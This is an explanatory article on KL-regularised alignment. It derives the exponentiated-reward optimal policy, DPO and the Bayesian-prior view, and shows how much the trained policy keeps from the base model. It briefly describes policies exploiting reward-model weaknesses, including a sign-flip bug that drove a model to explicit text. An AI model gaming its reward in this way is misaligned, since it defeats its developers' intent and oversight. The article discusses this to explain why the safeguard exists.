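# KL-regularised alignment: the exponentiated-reward policy and the lasting influence of the base model

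## Background: rewards, base models and the KL penalty

KL-regularised alignment is a way of training a language model to give better responses while keeping it close to the model it started as. Developers score each response with a number, the reward, and adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. They also subtract a penalty that grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's probability distribution is from that of a fixed earlier model. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward comes from people's judgements of responses.

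### Language models as distributions over responses

A language model takes a text as input and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce a response, a program draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws an end marker. The probability of a response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it.

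A language model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers to a prompt, with most of the probability on a tiny share of them. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Papers on reward training therefore call the language model a policy, and usually treat one complete response as one action.

Developers build the model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust its parameters to make the next token more probable across a very large collection of text, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in a textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. When asked to continue a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the pretrained Llama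 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, internet gambling rules and calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, comes next. Developers keep the next-token objective but switch the data to prompts paired with good responses, and compute the loss only on the response tokens. Reward training usually follows, though Lambert describes recent recipes that alternate several rounds of both, or train separate specialists and then merge them into one model.

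Reward training measures the KL penalty against a fixed model, the base model π₀, which papers also call the reference policy. It is usually a frozen copy of the instruction-tuned model, while reward training updates another copy. The name can be confusing because many practitioners use "base model" to mean the pretrained model, which has sometimes also served as π₀. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used the pretrained model as π₀ for summarising, and a version with extra training on books for continuing stories. An earlier reward-trained checkpoint can also serve as π₀, in which case the base model already carries the effects of a previous reward.

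### Where the rewards come from

People find it hard to score text consistently. When Ziegler and colleagues tried ratings from 1 to 10, good raters used the scale differently, and their scores drifted as the model changed. Comparisons work better. A rater picks the best of two or more responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to these choices. The reward model is normally a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number, r(x,y).

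The link between the number and the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. For two responses a and b to the prompt x,

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x,a) − r(x,b)])).

The probability that a rater prefers one response to another is modelled as the logistic function of the first response's reward minus the second's. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training the reward model raises the probability it assigns to the choices raters made.

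The formula uses only differences in reward. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no predicted choice, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons cannot determine an absolute level of reward. Developers set one by convention. If 60% of raters prefer a to b, the best-fitting difference in reward is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, whether every rater was nearly indifferent or the raters fell into two camps with firm and opposite views. Disagreement is common in practice. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four texts themselves, two of them chose the same one only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks.

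For some tasks, a program can supply the reward instead of a reward model. Lambert gives the example of a prompt asking for the sum of all primes below 20. The checker extracts the final answer from the response and returns 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the checker runs the response against a set of tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it is the main method used to train models that reason at length before answering.

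### Measuring the distance from the base model

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if developers maximised only the average reward, the optimal model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on the few that tie for first place. Neither a perfect reward nor a perfect search over responses would prevent this, because any probability on a lower-scoring response reduces the average.

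The KL divergence gives developers something to set against the reward. For a new policy π and base model π₀ it is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where the sum runs over all responses y. In words: draw responses from the new policy, take the log of how many times more likely each one is than under the base model, and average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

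Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The base model gives A 90% and B 10%, and the new policy gives each 50%. Response A has become less likely and contributes 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) = −0.29 to the KL divergence. Response B has become five times as likely and contributes 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) = 0.80. The divergence is the sum, 0.51 nats.

Swapping the two distributions gives a different number, because the average then runs over responses drawn from the base model. The gap between the two directions can be very large:

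| Base model (A / B) | New policy (A / B) | KL(π‖π₀) | KL(π₀‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 50% / 50% | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 99.9% / 0.1% | 50% / 50% | 2.76 | 0.69 |
| 90% / 10% | 100% / 0% | 0.11 | infinite |

RLHF uses the direction of the KL divergence shown in the third column. In the second row, the new policy often gives a response that the base model almost never gave, and the divergence is more than five times that of the first row. In the last row, the new policy never gives B, yet the divergence is only 0.11 nats. The penalty is therefore severe when the new policy often gives responses that were very unlikely under the base model, but mild when it drops a response that was already uncommon.

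A real model has too many possible responses to sum over, so training programs estimate the divergence from the responses they already sample, adding up the log-ratios token by token. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 10 nats on continuations of 24 tokens. At that divergence, the trained policy gives each token in a typical sampled continuation roughly 1.5 times the probability the base model does, which compounds to a factor of about 22,000 for the whole continuation.

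### The objective and the reasons for it

Putting reward and penalty together gives the KL-regularised objective. Over all policies π, maximise

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where E is the average over prompts and over responses drawn from π, and β is a positive number that developers choose. Notation varies from paper to paper (λ and τ are common for the same weight). In the two-response example, let B have reward 1 and A reward 0. Moving from the base model's 10% on B to 50% raises the average reward by 0.4 and costs 0.51β. With β = 1 the move is a net loss, and with β = 0.5 it is a gain. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the solution as halving β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards beside it.

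One reason to add the penalty is to keep the text fluent and relevant. In the story experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, raters judged only whether a continuation was happy or vividly descriptive, and the team relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. Policies that moved further from the base model earned more reward but wrote less natural text. A bug during the project showed that the penalty could preserve fluency without controlling content. The bug reversed the sign of the reward, but it also altered the penalty in a way that still kept the model close to natural language. Because raters had been told to mark sexually explicit text very low, the model learned overnight to produce only such text, in fluent prose.

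Another reason for the penalty is to keep responses varied. The term −KL(π‖π₀) splits exactly into two parts: the entropy of π, which is larger the more widely the policy spreads its probability, and the average log-probability of its responses under π₀. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, describe the penalty as an entropy bonus that deters collapse onto a single kind of output. Korbak and colleagues argue that a full distribution is useful even when a user needs only one good summary, because it also carries information about the model's uncertainty and because the single most probable output is often a poor one. However, the second part of the term favours responses that were already likely under the base model, which can conflict with the entropy part.

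The remaining reason for the penalty is that the reward model is reliable only on text similar to what raters compared, much of which comes from the base model or a model close to it. If the policy moves far from the base model, it produces responses that the reward model can't score reliably, and training then favours the ones whose scores are too high. Liu and colleagues give this as the main argument for the penalty, since without it the policy may exploit the reward model's weaknesses and not improve at all. The argument is weaker when the reward comes from an exact check of a sum or a program, because the check works equally well on unfamiliar text.

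### Early history, 2016 to 2022

The KL penalty predates chat assistants. KL control was already a branch of control theory when Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to a pretrained sequence model in *Sequence Tutor*. Their models were small recurrent networks that generated melodies and descriptions of molecules. For melodies, the reward came from rules of music theory, and the penalty came from a frozen copy of the pretrained network. The team combined the two because hand-written rules leave out most of what makes a tune good, and networks trained only on data produced tunes that wandered. They also tried a simpler scheme that added the frozen network's log-probability to the reward, but its optimal policy is deterministic. The KL penalty avoids this problem because it also includes an entropy term.

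Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty to a Transformer language model, the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, and replaced written rules with a reward model trained on human choices. After tuning with 5,000 comparisons, raters preferred the tuned model's story continuations to the original's 88% of the time when the goal was happy text and 86% when it was descriptive text. The method worked less well for summarising, where the tuned models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, probably because raters could check a copied sentence quickly.

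A year later, Stiennon and colleagues returned to summaries with larger models, closer supervision of raters and about 65,000 comparisons. They measured the KL penalty against a model that had supervised training on summaries, which became the standard practice. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model beat the human-written reference summaries in 61% of comparisons, while a model ten times its size with only supervised training did so in 43%.

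In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended the method from summaries to requests of every kind. They started from GPT-3 and used about 13,000 prompts for instruction tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reward training. Raters preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Scores on some standard language tests fell, but the team recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the reward training. OpenAI used nearly the same method for ChatGPT. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still include the KL penalty in 2026.

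All of these teams added the penalty for practical reasons, to keep the text readable, varied and similar to what the reward model was trained on. None of them argued that the base model's opinions, habits or blind spots deserved protection. But the KL divergence compares only probabilities, so it counts a shift in a political view in the same way as a shift in grammar. The objective also has an exact solution, in which each response's probability is proportional to its base-model probability times an exponential of its reward. This raises the question of what remains of the base model at that optimum.

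## Deriving the exponentiated-reward policy

The policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

The new probability of a response is its probability under the base model multiplied by a weight, exp(r/β), and divided by Z(x), where r is the response's reward. The partition function Z(x) is the sum of the weighted probabilities of all responses, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities add to one. A response with reward zero has a weight of 1, and the weight grows by a factor of about 2.7 each time the reward rises by β.

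Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, point out that the formula follows from the objective alone, whatever algorithm developers use to pursue it. How close any algorithm gets to the policy the formula describes is a separate question.

### The proof and the shortfall

An ideal policy can treat each prompt separately, so it is enough to solve the problem for one prompt and drop x from the notation. The objective is then the average, over responses drawn from π, of

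r(y) − β log[π(y)/π₀(y)].

The proof needs only a little algebra, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives it in a few lines. Rewrite the reward r(y) as β log exp(r(y)/β). Reward and penalty then merge into one logarithm:

objective = −β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ].

The denominator inside the logarithm resembles a probability distribution, but it adds up to Z instead of one. By the definition of π*, it equals Z · π*(y). Substituting this and moving the constant outside the sum gives

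objective = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The policy π now appears only in the KL term. β log Z depends only on the base model, the reward and β, so training does not change it. Since the KL term is zero at π = π* and positive for every other policy, π* is the unique best policy and its score is β log Z. Any other policy falls short by exactly β KL(π‖π*). The argument requires Z to be finite, and Dymetman (2026) notes in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* that this always holds when the reward has an upper limit.

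The penalty measures the policy's divergence from the base model, while the shortfall measures its divergence from π*. Maximising reward under a KL penalty is therefore the same task as imitating π*, a target distribution that nobody has samples from.

*EXACT* (2026) derives the policy by calculus, which makes it clearer why an exponential appears. Slightly raising the probability of a response y increases the expected reward at rate r(y) and the penalty at rate β(log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1). At the optimum, the difference between these rates must be the same for every response, because otherwise moving probability from one response to another would improve the score. So log[π(y)/π₀(y)] must equal r(y)/β plus a constant, and exponentiating both sides gives the formula. A penalty with a different shape would lead to a different function of the reward.

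### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the weighted probabilities are 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 for A, 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 for B and 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48 for C. They add up to Z = 2.79, and dividing by Z gives the new policy's probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

Halving β to 0.5 squares each exponential factor. The weighted probabilities become 0.50, 2.22 and 10.92, with Z = 13.64, and the policy becomes 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80.

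At β = 1, the probability of response B falls from 30% to 29%, although its reward of 1 is above the base model's average of 0.7. A response gains probability only if its reward is higher than β log Z, which here is 1.03. This threshold lies between the base model's average reward and the highest reward. It moves towards the highest reward as β shrinks, and is 1.31 at β = 0.5.

The shortfall identity is easy to check on these numbers. The best possible score at β = 1 is 1.03. The untrained base model has no penalty and scores its average reward, 0.70. A policy that always gives C gets a reward of 2 minus a penalty of log(1/0.2) = 1.61, which leaves 0.39, so putting all the probability on the best response is worse than not training at this β. At β = 0.5 the order reverses. Always giving C scores 1.20, the base model still scores 0.70, and the optimum is 1.31.

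A policy can also score close to the optimum while missing responses that π* gives. For example, a policy that never gives A but keeps B and C in the same proportion as π* has a shortfall of only 0.20 at β = 1, although π* gives A almost one time in five. If the policy dropped C instead, the shortfall would be 0.75. Because KL(π‖π*) is an average over the responses that the trained policy gives, losing a response lowers the score only slightly unless π* gives it often. A good score on the objective is therefore weak evidence that training has kept the less common responses in π*.

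### A penalty or a budget

Developers can also set a limit on the KL divergence from the base model and maximise average reward within it. This gives the same family of policies. Let π* be the optimal policy for some β, and let K be its divergence from the base model. Any other policy with a divergence of K or less has a penalty no larger than that of π*. If it also had a higher average reward, it would score higher than π* on the penalised objective, which is impossible because π* maximises that objective. So π* also has the highest average reward of any policy within K nats of the base model.

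| β | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.70 | 0 |
| 2 | 33% | 32% | 35% | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 18% | 29% | 53% | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 16% | 80% | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 0.01% | 1% | 99% | 1.99 | 1.55 |
| close to 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.00 | 1.61 |

As β falls, the divergence rises smoothly from 0 to 1.61 nats, so every budget in that range corresponds to one value of β. A budget above 1.61 nats has no further effect, since the policy already gives C every time.

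Dymetman also proves that, among all policies with a given average reward, the one closest to the base model in KL divergence has the exponential form. In the example, another policy could match π*'s average reward of 1.35 by giving C 67.5% of the time and A the rest of the time. Its KL divergence from the base model would be 0.68 nats, compared with 0.32 for π*.

Developers who fix β don't know in advance how large the divergence will be, while those who fix a divergence budget have to find the corresponding β. If the budget covers the average divergence over all prompts, the same β applies to every prompt, and prompts whose responses differ more in reward use more of the budget. A separate budget for each prompt would require a separate β for each.

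Ziegler and colleagues set a budget of this kind, with a target of 10 nats, and adjusted β automatically during training. The rule, described in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, takes the relative error between the measured divergence and the target, clips it to ±20%, and changes β by a tenth of that percentage. If the policy has moved too far, β grows by up to 2% per step, which pulls the policy back.

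### The same policy, token by token

The formula assigns probabilities to whole responses, but a language model produces one token at a time. The probability of the next token under π* is the sum of π* over all responses that begin with the text so far (the prefix) followed by that token, divided by the sum over all responses that begin with the prefix. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) goes through the steps. The base model's probability of a response is the product of its probabilities for the prefix, the next token and the continuation. Only the continuation varies within the first sum, so the next token's probability under π* is proportional to its probability under the base model times the average of exp(r/β) over continuations sampled from the base model.

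It helps to put this average on the same scale as the reward. Define the soft value of a prefix as

V(prefix) = β log E[exp(r/β)],

where the average E runs over the base model's continuations of that prefix. Then

π*(token | prefix) = π₀(token | prefix) · exp( [V(prefix + token) − V(prefix)] / β ).

The optimal policy raises the probability of a token if adding it increases the soft value, and lowers it otherwise. The soft value is β log Z before the first token and equals the reward after the last, when nothing is left to average over. Multiplying the corrections for all the tokens in a response cancels the values in between and gives the whole-response formula. *W2S-AlignTree* (2025) relates neighbouring values through the soft Bellman equation, a recursion in which the soft value of a prefix is β times the log of the average of exp(V/β) over possible next tokens. In principle, one could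 compute the soft values by working backwards from complete responses.

Soft values can differ a lot from average rewards. Suppose a user asks a difficult numerical question. The first token commits the model to either a rough estimate, which always earns a reward of 1, or a full calculation, which earns 3 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The base model starts an estimate 60% of the time and a calculation 40% of the time, and gets 10% of its calculations right. The average reward of a calculation is 0.3, below the 1 for an estimate. With β = 1, however, the average of exp(r/β) after starting a calculation is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20.1 = 2.91, so the soft value is log 2.91 = 1.07, slightly more than the estimate's 1. The optimal policy starts a calculation 42% of the time. It also gets 69% of its calculations right, because it reweights the later tokens in the same way. With β = 0.5, these figures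 rise to 79% and 98%.

The high soft value is justified only because the policy chooses how to continue. If the outcome depended on something outside the model, such as whether a search engine found the right page, reweighting later tokens could not improve the odds. The ordinary average of 0.3 would be the correct value, and the policy should start down that path only 25% of the time. Korbak, in *Aligning language models at Anthropic*, a page that collects posts and comments, describes the optimism bias that results from applying the exponential average to outside events as well. The agent acts as if the best next state would always occur, however unlikely it is. This problem doesn't arise in plain text generation, because the chosen token fully determines the next prefix.

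The distinction also matters for token-level training methods. In *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, Zhang (2026) analyses a common update that reweights each token by the ordinary expected reward after it, assuming the policy that generated the data completes the response. Multiplying these updates gives the whole-response optimum only in special cases. In the example, one such update at β = 1 would cut calculations to 25%, whereas the optimum raises them to 42%.

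Computing the soft values exactly is infeasible for a real model. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^2,500 sequences of 500 tokens, and the reward is usually assigned only at the end of a sequence. The calculation would also have to cover every candidate token at every position.

Estimating the soft value by sampling continuations from the base model can be inaccurate, because a few rare, excellent responses can dominate an average of exponentials. Suppose one continuation in 10,000 earns a reward of 10 and the rest earn 0. The true soft value is 1.16 with β = 1 and 5.39 with β = 0.5. A sample of 100 continuations has a 99% chance of containing none of the good ones, and the estimate is then 0 for either β. The error is worst when β is small, which is also when the reward should have the most influence.

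Tasks with a checkable answer pose a further difficulty. Computing the soft value of the first token in a proof requires knowing how often the base model's continuations end in a correct proof, and sampling from π* requires steering towards those that do. For a hard problem, this can be as difficult as solving it. Korbak and colleagues note that the optimal distribution may also lie outside the set that a network of a given design can represent. So π* is well defined, but available models may be unable to implement it.

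### From the policy back to the reward

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to use the formula without computing Z. Taking the logarithm of both sides and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

In the three-response example at β = 1, C's probability rose from 20% to 53%. The log of the ratio of the new probability to the old is 0.97, and adding log Z = 1.03 recovers C's reward of 2. For A, the log-ratio is −1.03, and adding log Z recovers its reward of 0.

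The term β log Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt. In the difference between two rewards it cancels:

r(x,a) − r(x,b) = β log[π*(a|x)/π₀(a|x)] − β log[π*(b|x)/π₀(b|x)].

The Bradley–Terry model needs only this difference, so developers can skip the separate reward model and insert the log-ratios of the language model they are training. Write w for the response that the rater preferred, l for the other one, and σ for the logistic function. The loss for one comparison is

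−log σ( β log[π(w|x)/π₀(w|x)] − β log[π(l|x)/π₀(l|x)] ),

and training minimises its average over the dataset. This is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It turns the problem into ordinary classification on a fixed set of comparisons, and the model doesn't have to generate any text during training.

At the start, π equals π₀, so both log-ratios are zero and the model gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. Each training step makes w more likely and l less likely. The step is larger when the model ranks the pair incorrectly, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the text could degenerate without this weighting. Even a small reward gap can require a very large change in probability. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 1 requires a gap of 10 between the log-ratios, so the probability of w relative to l has to grow by a factor of about 22,000.

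The quantity β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] is the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form can represent every reward function, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Adding such a term changes neither the predicted choices nor the optimal policy. Each group of rewards that differ only by such a term contains one for which Z(x) = 1 at every prompt, and this is the implicit reward.

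Conversely, any policy that gives positive probability to the same responses as the base model is exactly optimal, with Z equal to 1, if its implicit reward is used as the reward. So a model trained by any method, or even one whose probabilities were changed at random, is the exponentiated-reward policy for some reward. The formula therefore gives no information about a trained model until someone specifies the reward separately, for example with a reward model fitted beforehand or a program that checks answers. In DPO, the comparisons specify the reward, but they cover only a small part of all possible responses.

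Z cancels only between two responses to the same prompt, so it stays in the equation when developers have just one response and its score. Zhang handles this case with another identity, in which β log Z equals the base model's average reward plus β KL(π₀‖π*). In the three-response example, these terms are 0.70 and 0.33, so β log Z is 1.03. Since π* is unknown, Zhang's method substitutes the current policy and updates the estimate during training. It also measures the KL penalty against the policy that generated the data, so the "base model" in its version of the formula is a recent checkpoint.

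### The base model as a prior

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence, then divides by a constant so that the probabilities sum to one. Korbak and colleagues interpret π* as a Bayesian posterior, with the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence provided by the reward.

We can sample from π* using rejection sampling. We first subtract a constant from all the rewards so that the highest is zero, which leaves π* unchanged. Then exp(r/β) lies between 0 and 1, so we can use it as the probability of accepting a response. We draw responses from the base model until one is accepted. In the three-response example at β = 1, the shifted rewards are −2, −1 and 0, and the acceptance probabilities are 14%, 37% and 100%. About 38% of draws are accepted, and 53% of those are C, which matches the formula. So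 π* is the base model conditioned on its response being accepted.

On this view, reward training is an instance of variational inference, a standard statistical technique for approximating a posterior that is too complicated to compute. Variational inference searches a manageable family of distributions for the member closest to the posterior in KL divergence. The shortfall identity shows that KL-regularised training does the same over the distributions that a network can represent.

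Korbak and colleagues see a practical benefit in separating the choice of a target distribution from its approximation. A system can fail because its target was wrong or because training never reached the target, and the remedies are different. The target also need not come from exponentiating a reward. To rule out swear words, developers could give every response that contains one a weight of zero and every other response a weight of one. The remaining responses would keep their relative probabilities under the base model. Training is only one way to approximate the target, and rejection sampling and similar methods can do so during generation.

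They also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework. Reward maximisation fails without the KL term. Generative distributional control, which minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π*‖π), is not equivalent to reinforcement learning but gets results comparable with KL-regularised training. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximises reward. This evidence shows that matching a distribution can be enough, but not that the Bayesian target is the right one, because a developer who added the penalty purely as a safeguard would expect the same results.

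The word "evidence" also needs some care, because a smaller β moves the posterior further from the prior without any new observation. If the reward comes from a Bradley–Terry model, β = 1 is the natural reference point. When raters prefer one response to another by 3 to 1, training with β = 1 triples its probability relative to the other. With β = 0.1, the factor is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, as if ten independent pieces of evidence of that strength all favoured the same response. Developers choose β by looking at results, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account so far gives little guidance on such choices.

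The formula for π* has the same form as the Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics, which is much older than language models. In that distribution, the probability that a system at a fixed temperature is in a given state is proportional to exp(−energy/temperature). The reward corresponds to minus the energy, β to the temperature, and the base model's probabilities to the starting weights of the states. A small β corresponds to a cold system, which settles into its lowest-energy states.

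Researchers in control theory arrived at the same solution in the 2000s. Dymetman credits Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007) with problems in which an agent incurs a KL penalty for departing from its default behaviour, and Ziebart (2010) with the version in which the default is uniform. Levine's 2018 tutorial presents the general idea under the name "control as inference", in which one assumes that the agent behaved optimally and infers which actions it must have taken. According to Dymetman, language-model researchers mostly rediscovered these results independently.

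### Should the best policy be random?

Korbak posted the argument on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, agreed that separating the target from its approximation was valuable, but he doubted the target. He wrote that in practice training should often aim for a deterministic policy, because the optimal action is not random and the model should give the output that looks best in light of its beliefs. If users want ten different answers, he argued, the reward should include a term for variety, and staying close to web text is an odd way of getting it. He considered the KL penalty "more of a hack" that keeps the policy exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up.

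The three-response example supports this objection if the rewards are accurate. At β = 1, π* gives the worst response 18% of the time and the best one only 53%, and a user who needs a single answer gains nothing from this randomness. Uncertainty about the rewards doesn't by itself justify it. Someone who is unsure which of three treatments works best should still choose the one with the highest expected benefit. Bayes' rule is a way to update beliefs, so computing the posterior π* doesn't determine which action to choose.

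Always taking the most probable response under π* would not fix this. That response maximises log π₀(y) + r(y)/β, so it still depends on the base model. In the example, A is the most probable response for any β above about 2.2, although it has the lowest reward.

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, agreed with Korbak, but largely for reasons other than variety. Hubinger didn't expect people ever to give reliable feedback on tasks as complex as telling the truth. If feedback will always have flaws, staying close to existing data limits how far training can exploit them. Hubinger also wanted the trained model to remain a conditioned version of the original predictor, since accurate prediction may be what developers want from it.

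Korbak similarly replied to Christiano that web text may already roughly match human preferences. If so, the reward only has to adjust the distribution and be accurate on text similar to web text, which is easier than specifying good behaviour from scratch. Korbak added that a Bayesian should still have a prior and not trust a reward model blindly. In reply to another commenter, Korbak traced the disagreement to what people want a language model to be. Closeness to the original distribution may have value in itself if people consult the model for knowledge and common sense, but it may be only a means to an end if the model makes decisions in the world.

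Much of the dispute is about how far to trust the reward. Christiano's case is strong when the reward is accurate and only one answer is needed, and the randomness of π* is then a drawback. If the reward is flawed, the base model contributes information that the reward lacks, and discarding it is risky. But this argument depends on the base model being right where the reward is wrong. The formula multiplies the base model's probabilities by the exponentiated reward either way, so π* inherits the base model's biases along with its knowledge.

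## What the formula keeps from the base model

How much π* inherits from the base model is easiest to see by comparing two responses, a and b, to the same prompt. Rearranging the equation behind DPO, in which Z(x) cancels, gives

log[π*(a|x)/π*(b|x)] = log[π₀(a|x)/π₀(b|x)] + [r(x,a) − r(x,b)]/β.

The odds of one response against another are the ratio of their probabilities. The new log odds equal the base log odds plus the reward gap divided by β. The base model and the reward contribute separately, and no third response affects the comparison. In the three-response example, the base odds of C against A were 0.2 to 0.5, or 0.4. With β = 1, the reward gap of 2 multiplies these odds by e², or about 7.4. The new odds are about 2.96, which is the ratio of the new probabilities, 53% and 18%.

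### Equal rewards preserve the base ratio

If two responses have the same reward, the second term is zero and the new odds equal the base odds for every β. Suppose a checker accepts two proofs of a theorem, and the base model gives one 30% of the time and the other 0.3%. Training can make both more likely, but the first remains 100 times as likely as the second. This is one reason *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) traces the loss of variety to the objective itself.

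*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for any other, π* multiplies the base model's probability of each correct response by the same factor, exp(1/β) / (1 − c + c·exp(1/β)), where c is the base model's chance of being correct. With c = 10% and β = 0.5, the factor is 4.5, so the policy is correct 45% of the time. Its correct answers have the same relative frequencies as in the base model.

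Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, also prove the result by grouping responses that earn the same reward. The KL divergence is then exactly the sum of the divergence between the group totals and the average divergence within the groups. Changing the base model's relative probabilities within a group increases the penalty without increasing the reward, so the optimal policy keeps them. Any feature that varies only within such groups, such as tone or the order of the arguments, therefore keeps its base frequencies within each group.

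Exact ties in reward are common when a program checks answers but rare when a reward model outputs a decimal number. If two equally good responses differ in reward by 0.05, the gap multiplies their odds by about 1.05 at β = 1 and by about 148 at β = 0.01. At small β, noise in the reward model can therefore override the ratio of the two responses' probabilities under the base model.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that two responses that get the same score from a checker are not necessarily equally correct. If the checker reads only the final number, a sound derivation and a lucky guess both score 1, and π* keeps the base model's ratio of derivations to guesses.

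### Responses the base model never gives

If the base model gives a response zero probability, the optimal policy does too, however high the reward, because the formula multiplies the base model's probability by a finite weight. The objective also rules out such a response, because a policy that sometimes gave it would have an infinite KL divergence from the base model. The weight exp(r/β) is always positive, so a response that was possible under the base model stays possible. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) states that every optimal policy has the same support as the base model, meaning the same set of possible responses.

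*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that if the base model has no chance of solving a problem, every policy with a finite penalty earns zero reward, and the best one is the base model. The base model is also optimal if it always succeeds, since its reward is already as high as possible.

Real language models almost never assign a response a probability of exactly zero. Wu and colleagues note that the softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities, gives every token a positive probability, and therefore every finite response too. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) bounds how far a reward can raise even a tiny probability. If rewards lie between −B and B, no response's probability rises or falls by more than a factor of exp(2B/β). This holds because π* multiplies each base probability by exp(r/β)/Z,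 where Z is an average of the same exponentials, so both exp(r/β) and Z lie between exp(−B/β) and exp(B/β).

For a reward of 0 or 1, the largest possible factor is exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A problem that the base model solves once in 10,000 attempts then has a success rate of 69% under π*. If the base model solves it once in a million attempts, the rate is 2.2%, and if once in a trillion, the rate is negligible. At β = 0.05 the factor is 485 million, and success on the one-in-a-million problem becomes almost certain. β therefore strongly affects how much of the base model's range of answers is effectively closed off.

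Wu and colleagues compared reasoning models with the models they were trained from, using thousands of attempts per question. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, succeeded on 96% of single attempts and its starting model on 12%, but both models solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts at each. Across all the benchmarks, a later version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved at least once.

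The small number of new solutions fits the formula, but the lost solutions do not, because with a 0/1 reward π* never makes a correct response less likely. Some of the new and lost solutions may be due to chance, since even 8,192 failures in a row only show, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 0.04%.

### Very large and very small β

As β grows, r/β shrinks towards zero for every response, so all the weights and Z approach 1, and π* approaches the base model.

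In the opposite limit, as β goes to zero, the policy becomes the base model restricted to the highest-reward responses it can give, with their probabilities rescaled to add to one. To see this, divide every weight by the weight of the highest reward among the responses that the base model can give. The best-scoring responses then have a weight of 1, while a response whose reward is lower by a gap d has a weight of exp(−d/β), which vanishes as β goes to zero. A single best response gets all the probability, but if several tie, the base model still determines their shares, even though the penalty has become negligible.

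Song and Zhu also derive how quickly the policy approaches this limit. The average reward falls short of the maximum by roughly d · (q₁/q₀) · exp(−d/β), where d is now the gap between the highest and second-highest reward, and q₀ and q₁ are the base probabilities of earning those rewards, respectively. In the three-response example at β = 0.2, the shortfall is about 1 × 1.5 × exp(−5) ≈ 0.01, which matches the average reward of 1.99 found earlier.

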